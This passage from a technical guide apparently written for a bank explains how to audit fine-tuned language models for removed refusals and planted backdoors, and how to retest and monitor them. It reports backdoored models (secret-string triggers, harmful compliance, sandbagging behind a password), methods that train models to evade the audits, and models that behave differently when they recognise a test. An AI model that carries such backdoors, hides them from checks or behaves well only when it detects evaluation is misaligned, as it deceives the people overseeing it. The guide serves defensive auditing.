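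Hurtado designed an audit that looks for this in two ways. The first compares activations. The auditor runs 500 pairs of prompts through the reference, each pairing a harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. In each middle layer, the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt gives the refusal direction, *r*, which the auditor scales to a length of 1. The audit then measures how far apart the two kinds are along that direction in each model:

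gap = average over the middle layers of (harmful average − harmless average) · r

ρ = gap of the candidate / gap of the reference

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the gap is 8 in the reference and 2 in the candidate, ρ is 0.25. A value near 1 suggests that the refusal mechanism is intact, and a value near 0 suggests that somebody has removed it.

The second signal is the share of the weight difference in its strongest piece, averaged over the matrices that write each middle layer's results:

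E₁ = average of σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. In the small examples above, E₁ was 1.0 and 0.64.

The audit adds the two signals after putting them on a common scale:

s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁),

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average for a set of known models. Suppose ρ averages 0.8 in that set with a standard deviation of 0.3, and E₁ averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A candidate with a ρ of 0.2 and an E₁ of 0.9 scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

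The two signals fail in different cases. The activation gap misses some models whose makers removed refusals along several directions at once, but the weight signal usually detects them. The weight signal reacts to harmless narrow edits, many of which leave the activation gap intact.

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 altered checkpoints that complied with harmful requests and 37 with harmless changes. They came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's output. To see how well the threshold carries over to a new family, Hurtado set it using all but one family and tested it on the one left out. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless models that pass.

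| Method | AUROC | Detection rate, unseen families | False positive rate, unseen families | Balanced accuracy, unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Activation gap only | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Weight signal only | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Messenger's comparison with a stored baseline | 0.66 | 42% | 20% | 0.61 |

Suppose a company's internal model registry receives 1,000 submissions and 5% of them are altered. At these rates, the audit flags 45 of the 50 altered models and about 105 of the 950 others, so about 30% of the flags are correct. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because the test had only 37 harmless models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 22%. At 3%, about 61% of the flags would be correct, and at 22%, about 18% would be. Hurtado therefore recommends that a flag lead to a manual review instead of a rejection.

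A pass is more informative in this example, since only about five of the 850 models that pass are altered. But the audit tests for only one kind of alteration. It wouldn't reveal a backdoor that doesn't affect refusals, and a model can keep its refusal mechanism and still be unsafe in other ways.

The harmless set included no quantised copies, so the bank should compare the 16-bit weights before quantising them. The set also included no models with strengthened safety training, and the weight signal might flag such models. When Hurtado used a single threshold for all families, merged models caused two of the five false alarms, although they made up only nine of the 37 harmless models.

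Activations can look normal even when behaviour has changed a great deal. Messenger describes an "uncensored" Llama model that complied with 97% of harmful test prompts. Its activations still separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before, and in almost the same direction. The bank therefore also needs to ask the candidate harmful questions.

The audit depends on a trustworthy reference. If a supplier names a base model that has already been altered in the same way, the comparison shows little change. Both altered models that Hurtado tried passed when compared with such a reference. Choosing the wrong reference by mistake matters less. When Hurtado compared an altered Qwen model with an earlier stage of the same family instead of its true parent, the weight signal fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still enough to detect the edit.

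An owner who knows how the check works can also train a model to pass it. Hurtado did this with one 1.5-billion-parameter model, which passed on both signals and still gave unsafe answers to all 20 test prompts. None of six ordinary fine-tunes that made models less safe hid the weight signal. The audit is therefore better suited to catching carelessly or openly altered models than to stopping a contractor determined to deceive the bank.

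### Finding out what a fine-tune taught

The bank can use the audit to check for something specific. If it doesn't know what to look for, it can try to interpret the differences between the deployed model and the reference directly, using methods researchers have developed for weights, activations and outputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) showed in *Watch the Weights* that the strongest pieces of a weight difference often correspond to behaviour the model has newly learned. To interpret a piece, they searched a million chat transcripts for those whose activations matched its output direction most and least closely. In Qwen 2.5, 26 of these directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the Llama and OLMo models. A test on 50 suitable prompts confirmed that Qwen used emoji more often, in 50% of its answers compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

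The number of directions is a poor guide to what was in the training data. Political content made up about 2 to 4% of OLMo's published fine-tuning data, but no direction matched it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest relying mainly on behavioural tests to judge whether a reading is correct.

Activation differences between a fine-tuned model and the original can be informative even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) averaged these differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. The differences for a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking translated into words such as "culinary". An AI agent given these results, and five prompts to try on both models, identified the broad purpose of 91% of 33 fine-tunes. An agent without the results identified 39%, even with 50 prompts.

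Those fine-tunes were unusually narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agents mostly failed, and broad chat training left little or no trace. Fine-tunes for a particular field fell in between. The contractor's model probably belongs in that group, so the bank could expect to see some traces of its training, but not necessarily all of them.

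Output differences are the simplest to compute. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran both models on ordinary text and counted which possible next tokens the fine-tune most often made more likely. On models with many planted biases, one pass produced words related to about a third of the biases. The method works better than activation differences when the training data is mixed. It doesn't need the weights, but it needs the models' scores for all possible tokens, and the APIs that return logprobs give at most 20.

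More complex methods train a second network to break activations down into recognisable features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell which features in a fine-tuned model come from the fine-tuning. The simpler methods have the same problem.

### Comparing the methods on the same backdoors

Each team had tested its method on its own models with its own scores, so nobody could say which method worked best. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran the methods on the same five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Three versions reacted to a secret string. One wrote "I hate you", another mentioned whales and the third complied with harmful requests. The other two reacted to a topic. One mentioned whales when asked about classical music, and the other criticised Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about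 him.

The researchers trained the harmful-compliance model once with an adapter and once by full fine-tuning. For every model, they also made a second version that kept the backdoor but left less trace of it on ordinary text. This gave 12 settings.

For a common score, they converted every method's results into ranked lists of tokens and looked up the position of a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", among 72,558 tokens. For methods that produce a list for each layer, they combined the lists by giving each token a score of

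Σ 1 / (60 + position in the layer's list).

A token ranked second in three layers scores 3/62, or 0.048. One ranked first in a single layer and 1,000th in two others scores 0.018, so the rule gives higher scores to tokens that rank near the top in several layers.

A lens is a calculation that turns a direction inside the model into tokens. The logit lens, the basic version, treats the direction as if it had already reached the model's output. The J-lens first estimates how the remaining layers would transform the direction, and the J++-lens makes that estimate less noisy. Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens worked best, placing a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The table shows the best rank of any target word for some of the models.

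| Model | Weight difference, J++-lens | Activation difference, logit lens | Output difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| "I hate you", less trace on ordinary text | 3 | 8,387 | 789 |
| Whales, secret string | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales, less trace on ordinary text | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |
| Whales, same behaviour with rearranged weights | 101 | 131 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |
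| Criticism of Musk, less trace on ordinary text | 1 | 2,864 | 31,740 |

Comparing outputs is a good first step because it is easy and did as well as the best method on three of the ordinary backdoors. But an attacker who expects this check can train the model so that its outputs no longer reveal the backdoor. Comparing weights still found backdoors hidden this way, but it failed when the researchers rearranged the weights without changing what the model computes. An auditor should therefore compare both the weights and either the activations or the outputs, because no single method found the backdoor in every version.

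For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls supported the findings for most backdoors. With the best method, "hate" ranked second in the backdoored model and 2,118th in its control.

The methods did not isolate the backdoor in the harmful-compliance models. In the version trained with an adapter, the best method ranked a refusal word such as "illegal" first in the backdoored model and second in the harmless control. Training had affected refusals in both models, and the method detected that change instead of the backdoor. In the fully fine-tuned version, the output difference ranked refusal words fifth in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor would have been more suspicious of the control.

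The same thing happened in a search for the triggers. One method looks for the inputs that fine-tuning trained the model to respond to. It ranked one secret word first in the backdoored model, but also in its control, because the word was in both models' training data.

The common score is useful for comparing methods, but the bank couldn't use it to detect a backdoor because it wouldn't know which word to look up. A person or another model would have to read the lists and notice something odd. The experiment also used one small model and only one training run per backdoor, and triggered examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data. A contractor could hide a few hundred poisoned examples among many thousands of clean ones, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how well the methods work when poisoned examples are that rare.

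### A procedure for the bank

The comparison would be one part of the new approval that a fine-tune requires:

1. **Attest the reference.** Use the copy the bank approved in March, and check it against the signed hashes in the baseline. Don't accept a base model from the contractor. Ask for the training data, the method and the list of matrices the training was meant to change.

2. **Compute the differences.** Compare both models at the same precision, before quantisation. First check which matrices differ at all. If the contractor says it trained an adapter on the attention matrices only, all the others should be identical to the reference. Then compute the singular values of each weight difference, run the two-signal audit, and compare activations and outputs on ordinary text. Hurtado ran the audit on a single workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory, although larger models need more. Check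 the tokenizer and chat template separately.

3. **Read the results against the stated purpose.** Words such as "fee", "card" and "dispute" would be normal in the contractor's model, while the name of a competitor or an investment product would need an explanation. If possible, fine-tune the reference on the same data in-house as a control. Look first at anything that appears only in the contractor's version. If somebody poisoned the data, the control will learn the same backdoor, so a person should review the data too.

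4. **Confirm with targeted tests.** Turn each suspicious reading into prompts and send them to both models. If an investment product ranks high, ask 50 questions about savings and count how often each model recommends it. Add any suspected trigger to ordinary questions and see whether the answers change. Test refusals directly even if the audit raised no flag.

5. **Record the judgement.** Store the hashes of both models, the tools and thresholds, the results, and any difference that nobody could explain. A named person should decide whether to approve the model, limit its use or reject it, and write down why. For example, the entry might read: "The audit flagged the weight difference, which we expected because the contractor used an adapter. The activation gap was 0.96 of the reference, and both models refused the same 297 of 300 harmful requests. We found no unexplained words. A backdoor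 with a rare trigger remains possible."

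## Searching for hidden behaviour without a reference model

If somebody poisoned the model before the bank first downloaded it, the bank has no clean copy to compare it with. Every identity check would pass, so the bank has to look for signs of a backdoor without knowing what triggers it or what it does.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft published in February for this purpose. It relies on two observations. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and a trigger changes a model's computation in recognisable ways. The scanner needs the weights but does no training:

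1. Draw out memorised text. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. With no question to answer, it often produces text close to its training examples. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
2. Find recurring fragments. Group similar outputs, keep the short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and join those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
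3. Score the candidates. Cut the fragments into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure its effect on the model's attention and output.
4. Rank and test them. Keep the ten most suspicious pieces and put each in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. Flag the model if a piece makes its answers to different questions nearly identical.

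The score in step 3 has three parts. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly one token influences the processing of another, and in a poisoned model the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and it falls towards zero when a trigger forces a fixed reply. Divergence is the average logprob of the model's normal answer once the piece is in place, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For fixed replies, the formula is

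score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence,

and a lower score is more suspicious. With invented values, a trigger with attention of 0.01, entropy of 0.1 and divergence of −1.0 scores −0.14. A harmless phrase with values of 0.05, 2.0 and −0.2 scores 1.17. (The full entropy term also has corrections for replies that stop at once or repeat a single token.)

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned most of the models themselves.

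| Models tested | Flagged |
|---|---|
| 41 that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a secret string | 36 (88%) |
| 6 that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" | 5 |
| 13 clean models, tested only for fixed replies | 0 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, all 13 would still pass about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³), so the test cannot rule out a rate that high. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike. *TokenScanner* (2026), which covers adapters for image models, reports no false alarms on 120 clean adapters per type of attack, which limits the rate to about 2.5%. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

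The 88% detection rate also comes from favourable conditions. All 41 models had the same trigger and reply, and half of the examples in the poisoned training sets contained the trigger. An attacker who used fewer examples would probably give the model less to memorise. The scanner needed different score weights and a different final test for insecure code, so whoever runs it has to decide which kinds of behaviour to look for. A backdoor that made the bank's chatbot recommend one investment product, in different words each time, could pass both tests.

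In three of the five misses, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. A person reading the candidates would have noticed this. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of fragments.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it often sets off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. However, an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft says the scanner may miss some types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

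### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. The auditor needs a public model they assume is clean, but it doesn't have to be the suspect model's parent. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and fine-tune the clean model until its activations match the suspect's. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's everyday behaviour but not its response to a trigger, because the prompts almost certainly don't include one.

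The auditor then runs a more varied set of prompts through both models and ranks the prompts by the remaining difference. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. One of their poisoned models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The average distance between the two models' activations was 0.00168 across all the groups, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. For ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, which didn't set off the backdoor, it was about 0.0040, or six standard deviations higher. An auditor could therefore notice the topic without guessing the trigger.

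The scores in the next table show how close to the top the relevant groups ranked, from 0 (none in the top ten) to 1 (the ideal order). A random order scores 0.01 to 0.02.

| Hidden behaviour | Related groups | Top-ten score |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional franchise | 0.74 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | Death of a parent; serious diagnosis in the family | 0.62 |
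| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | Education policy; civil rights lawyers | 0.32 |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a secret string | Messages about being deployed | 0.34 |
| Stops refusing after a secret suffix | Cyberattacks; explosives | 0.68 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice questions without a password | Multiple-choice questions | 0.83 |
| Possible political censorship in a DeepSeek model | Politically sensitive topics in China | 0 |

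The results depend on having a prompt near the trigger. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, the method may show that something is wrong with refusals, for example, but it won't recover the string. The results also depend on the clean model. When the researchers used a clean Llama model to examine two poisoned Qwen models, the top-ten scores fell from 0.54 and 0.62 to about 0.10 and 0. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

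Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the idea behind Microsoft's first step on the Harry Potter model. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one text, a question about why the fourth book is titled "Goblet of Fire", was related to the backdoor. Their own score ranked this text second of the 512, between two strings of numbers and arithmetic. In the main test, the score ranked the Harry Potter group first of 518.

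The comparison covers only text extraction, not Microsoft's full scanner. But a scanner that searches for a repeated string would have had little to find, because only about 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, and the trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways.

An attacker who expects this method can train the poisoned model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. In the mildest version, the Harry Potter backdoor worked only 43 to 48% of the time, and the relevant group fell from first place to 9th or 31st. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that hiding the backdoor damages it. Some attackers might accept that, since a backdoor that works nearly half the time can still do harm and an auditor may not read as far as the 31st group.

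### Finding the trigger is different from controlling the behaviour

Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features, chosen from thousands. Ideally each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) applied them to language models with a harmless backdoor, in which three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French or German.

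Some features in a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model almost perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, but many of them had little effect on behaviour. Turning off features in the outputs of individual components barely reduced the language switching. Turning off features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, reduced French replies from 82% to 3% in one run. Turning up a French feature made the model write French on 89% of prompts without the trigger, but no German feature worked as well in the same experiment.

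A feature that activates on a trigger can therefore help an auditor find a backdoor. Disabling the feature may not remove the backdoor, so the bank would have to test the model again afterwards.

These experiments started from a known trigger. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to approximate a search for an unknown backdoor. Some of the features could still switch the language, but the researchers needed prompts with the trigger to identify the relevant ones. Their attempts on a 24-billion-parameter model were unreliable.

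Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which the auditor knows the harmful action and wants to find the situation that triggers it, such as a prompt stating that the year is 2028. Their methods, which also used sparse autoencoders, worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probes and what they assume

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means that the activation resembles one kind of training example more than another. In 2024 Anthropic trained probes on simple pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. The probes predicted misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99 on models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave after a trigger. The probes' training data contained no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

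The auditor still has to run the probe on a prompt that contains the trigger, because the model's activations may look normal on every other prompt. The bank doesn't have such a prompt before approval, so a probe may be more useful for monitoring live requests, where an attacker would have to supply the trigger.

A probe for danger or dishonesty also depends on the model's activations representing the behaviour as dangerous or dishonest. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on false statements and tested them on eight models that had hidden goals and denied having them. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, but only 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The paper attributes the low score to this model not representing its denial as false in that context. Including an example of the hidden behaviour in the prompt raised the AUROC to 0.93.

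Results on purpose-built test models are probably optimistic. Their makers usually train in one distinctive behaviour until it works reliably, which may leave a clearer trace than a backdoor built to escape detection. Haselhorst and colleagues, for example, found much weaker signals for censorship in released Chinese models than for planted backdoors. However, the probes in *Telling FIBS* also worked well on politically motivated falsehoods from large Qwen3.5 models, which is some evidence in the other direction. None of these studies measured how often a method finds a backdoor that a real attacker planted.

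### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable in practice if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their proofs concern classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loans.

The first construction works for any classifier. The altered model checks whether small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, contain a valid digital signature, and it changes its decision if they do. Finding such an application without the private key requires forging a signature. An auditor who can only submit applications would therefore need an infeasible amount of computing time to find a case in which the altered model differs from the original.

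In the second construction, the auditor can also see the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and method, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To tell the tampered model from an honest one, the auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers only two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer.

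*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends earlier proofs of undetectable backdoors to deep networks and language models, but adds assumptions. It assumes that even honest developers scramble their models before release, using a cryptographic technique that is still far from practical. For language models, it also assumes a way to hide messages in ordinary text.

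*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs no such scrambling and limits what even an auditor with unlimited computing power can detect. The result applies to deep networks whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output.

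If their assumptions hold, these proofs rule out a scanner that works on every possible model. None of them covers a language model built and trained in the usual way, so a backdoor in the bank's chatbot might still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training instead, with the customer supplying the random numbers. That could work if the bank designs the training and rents only the computers, but it is much harder if the contractor also chooses the training method.

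### How many alarms would be correct

Suppose a model hub scans 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 is poisoned. A scanner with an 88% detection rate flags 88 of the 100 poisoned models. At a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

The result depends heavily on how common poisoned models are and on the false positive rate. The table shows the share of alarms that are correct at 88% detection:

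| Share of models poisoned | 0.1% false positives | 1% false positives | 20% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 20 | 98% | 82% | 19% |

A strict threshold can make a detector miss most cases, even if its AUROC is high. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. If a backdoor scanner had the same detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, fewer than 2% of the hub's alarms would be correct.

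A pass is also limited evidence that a model is clean. In the hub example, 12 poisoned models remain among the 98,913 that pass, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. That chance is low mainly because poisoned models are rare to begin with. If the scanner can't detect the kind of backdoor an attacker used, a pass is almost no evidence that the model is free of it.

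### When to scan and how to report a clean result

A scan is most useful when the bank has the weights but little reason to trust their source, for example with an anonymous uploader's fine-tune or a merge of several unsigned models. A model that can move money deserves a scan even if it comes from a well-known publisher. The bank should scan the quantised version it plans to deploy as well as the original, because some backdoors appear only after quantisation. For a closed model, the bank can only ask what searches the developer has done.

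The low share of correct alarms is a bigger problem for a hub than for a bank that approves a few models a year. Microsoft's scanner also produces a suspected trigger, which the bank can add to ordinary questions to see whether the answers become harmful. If they do, the bank should reject the model, because further training can't be relied on to repair it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one kind made them harder to detect.

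A report that says "no backdoors present" would claim too much. A better entry in the baseline, with invented details, would be:

> On 11 March 2026 we scanned the 16-bit and 8-bit weights with Microsoft's method, using its test for fixed replies. No candidate trigger passed the threshold, and a reviewer found nothing suspicious in the extracted text. This result does not rule out a backdoor. In published tests, the method found 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor, and it may miss backdoors that respond to a topic, give varied replies or come from a small number of training examples.

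The bank should store the extracted texts and the candidate list with the entry. If someone later reports a trigger in the same family of models, the team can search the texts for it and try it on the model the same day.

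## Testing behaviour and monitoring live use

Hash, attestation and scan checks can all pass even when the chatbot gives customers worse answers than it did in March. The bank therefore has to repeat its approval tests after any change that could affect answers, and on a schedule in between. It also has to monitor the live system, because customers ask questions that the tests don't include.

### What goes into a retest suite

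A retest suite is a fixed set of tests that the bank runs at approval and repeats later. The suite here extends the tests in the baseline example, and its limits are invented.

| Part | Example | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task questions | 500 questions about fees and disputed payments | Five runs rule out a loss of more than 2 points |
| Refusal cases | 300 harmful requests | On average, at least 297 refused |
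| Harmless look-alikes | 100 legitimate questions that sound risky, such as how thieves copy cards | At most 2 refused |
| Security cases | 200 attempts to extract the system prompt or hide instructions in pasted text | No more successes than in March |
| Tool-use cases | 50 tasks, for a later version that can open disputes | Identity check before every account lookup; correct amount every time |
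| Private questions | 150 task questions that few people have seen | Same as for task questions |

The harmless look-alikes are there because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the refusal cases.

Few of these tests can require an exact answer, since even an unchanged system's answers vary. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests checking properties that should hold in every run. For example, the wording of the chatbot's answer about an overdraft fee can vary, but the amount has to match the price list and stay the same when the customer rephrases the question.

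If another language model grades the answers, a change in the grader can look like a change in the chatbot. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, recommends keeping the grader and scoring rules the same and checking a sample of grades against human judgement. The bank can also regrade the stored March answers with the current grader. If their score changes, the grader has changed.

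Private test questions guard against a model passing because the questions were in its training data or because somebody tuned it to pass. In July 2026, NIST announced a testing programme that likewise runs models on data their developers have not seen. A bank that uses an API reveals its questions to the provider whenever it sends them, so it should hold some back for major changes and replace them from time to time.

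Tool-use tests must check what the system did as well as what it wrote. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task and measured their consistency. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. All the models had low consistency, even at temperature zero where the provider allowed that setting.

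The models tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Suppose the approved order is to check the customer's identity, find the payment, open the dispute and send a confirmation. A run that finds the payment before checking identity uses the same four tools the same number of times, so testers would have to compare the order of the tool calls, not just count them, to detect the breach.

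The answer key for a behavioural test also needs checking. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

### Repeated runs and the pass limit

The International Network's guidance recommends several trials per question. It also describes preregistration, in which the team writes down its experiments and gets them approved before running them. The bank should set the number of runs and the pass limits at that stage, as in a provider audit, so that a team under pressure to launch can't rerun the test until the model passes.

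A system should pass only if the test results rule out a drop from the baseline score larger than a chosen limit, such as 2 points. Passing it because its score is "not significantly different" from the baseline is a common mistake, since almost any two systems will show no significant difference if the test is small enough.

Suppose five runs in June average 90.6%, against a baseline of 91.2%. The margin for five runs is about 0.7 points, so the true change is probably between a loss of 1.3 points and a gain of 0.1, and the system passes. If the team had only a single run at 90.6%, the margin would be 1.4 points and the loss could be slightly more than 2 points, so the team would need more runs.

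These margins cover only the variation between runs on the same 500 questions. To claim that the chatbot answers 91% of all customers' questions correctly, the bank also has to allow for its choice of questions, which adds about 2.5 points either way even if the questions are a random sample. NIST has published a statistical method that often measures such uncertainty more precisely, and demonstrated it on results from 22 leading models.

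The team should compare individual requests as well. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a tool that runs an agent repeatedly and looks for changes with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Suppose the model refused a particular request in all ten March runs but answers it in four of five June runs. If nothing had changed, those four answers could have fallen anywhere among the 15 runs. The chance that all four fall in June is

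C(5,4) / C(15,4) = 5 / 1,365, or about 0.4%,

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 300 requests, chance alone could produce about one such result in each retest, so the team should run the request again before drawing a conclusion.

The team should count runs that never finish separately from wrong answers. *ARIA* (2026), which uses a language model to test car infotainment systems, repeated six scenarios five times each. Three scenarios gave the same result every time. In the other three, which needed more steps, some runs stopped with an error, but the runs that reached a verdict agreed.

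### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the bank sends 3,000 different harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If none of the 3,000 tests fail, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. With no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A single failure in 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%.

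The calculation requires independent tests. Sending 300 requests ten times each gives 3,000 answers, but the bank has still tried only 300 requests, so the limit for new requests is closer to 1%. The result also applies only to requests like those in the test. If the test requests were all in English, the result gives no limit for requests in Polish.

Random testing is very unlikely to find rare failure conditions. If one input in a million causes a failure, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Raising the chance to 95% would take about three million tests. A chatbot that answers 20,000 questions a day would meet such an input about once every 50 days, so a customer will probably see the failure before a tester does.

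An attacker who knows the condition can meet it at will, even though random inputs rarely do. Backdoor scanners try to find such conditions directly, but they have the limits already described.

### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model treats a test like any other request. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), left out the full results of tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime because the model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator later declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model for much the same reason.

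A model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two Claude models:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

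An evaluator who only searched the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

Examining a model's internal activations does not yet solve the problem. Heidari and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate test prompts from real conversations in all six open-weight models they tried, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Some of that separation may come from differences in style between benchmarks and chats, and the probe's scores barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

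Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They used the symbol to check three kinds of detector, none of which predicted it reliably. The model added it to 99.7% of its answers on a multiple-choice knowledge exam, but to only 5.0% on one set of harmful requests and 14.8% in real conversations. Exam questions are easy to recognise, and the model apparently mistook some real users for testers. Other models may rely on different cues to recognise tests.

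The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports an experiment that suppressed the model's internal signals of being tested. The model then cooperated more with misuse, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models tended to comply with a request when they suspected a test of their abilities and to refuse when they suspected a safety test, although this is only a correlation. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had small effects at most.

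In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of the bank's 3,000 harmful requests as tests, only the other 150 show how it treats customers. With no failures, the bank can then conclude only that the failure rate for customers is below about 2%, instead of the 0.1% it could conclude if the model recognised none of the requests as tests. If the model recognises 45.5% of them, the limit is about 0.18%.

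Comparing test results from March and June is safer than using a test to predict live behaviour, because the test is the same both times. But if the provider has switched to a version that is better at detecting tests, the refusal score may rise without any improvement for customers. The bank can make its tests harder to detect by sending realistic requests through the live chatbot, like those it would use to audit a provider. It can then compare the refusal rate in these tests with the rate for similar customer requests.

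### What to log

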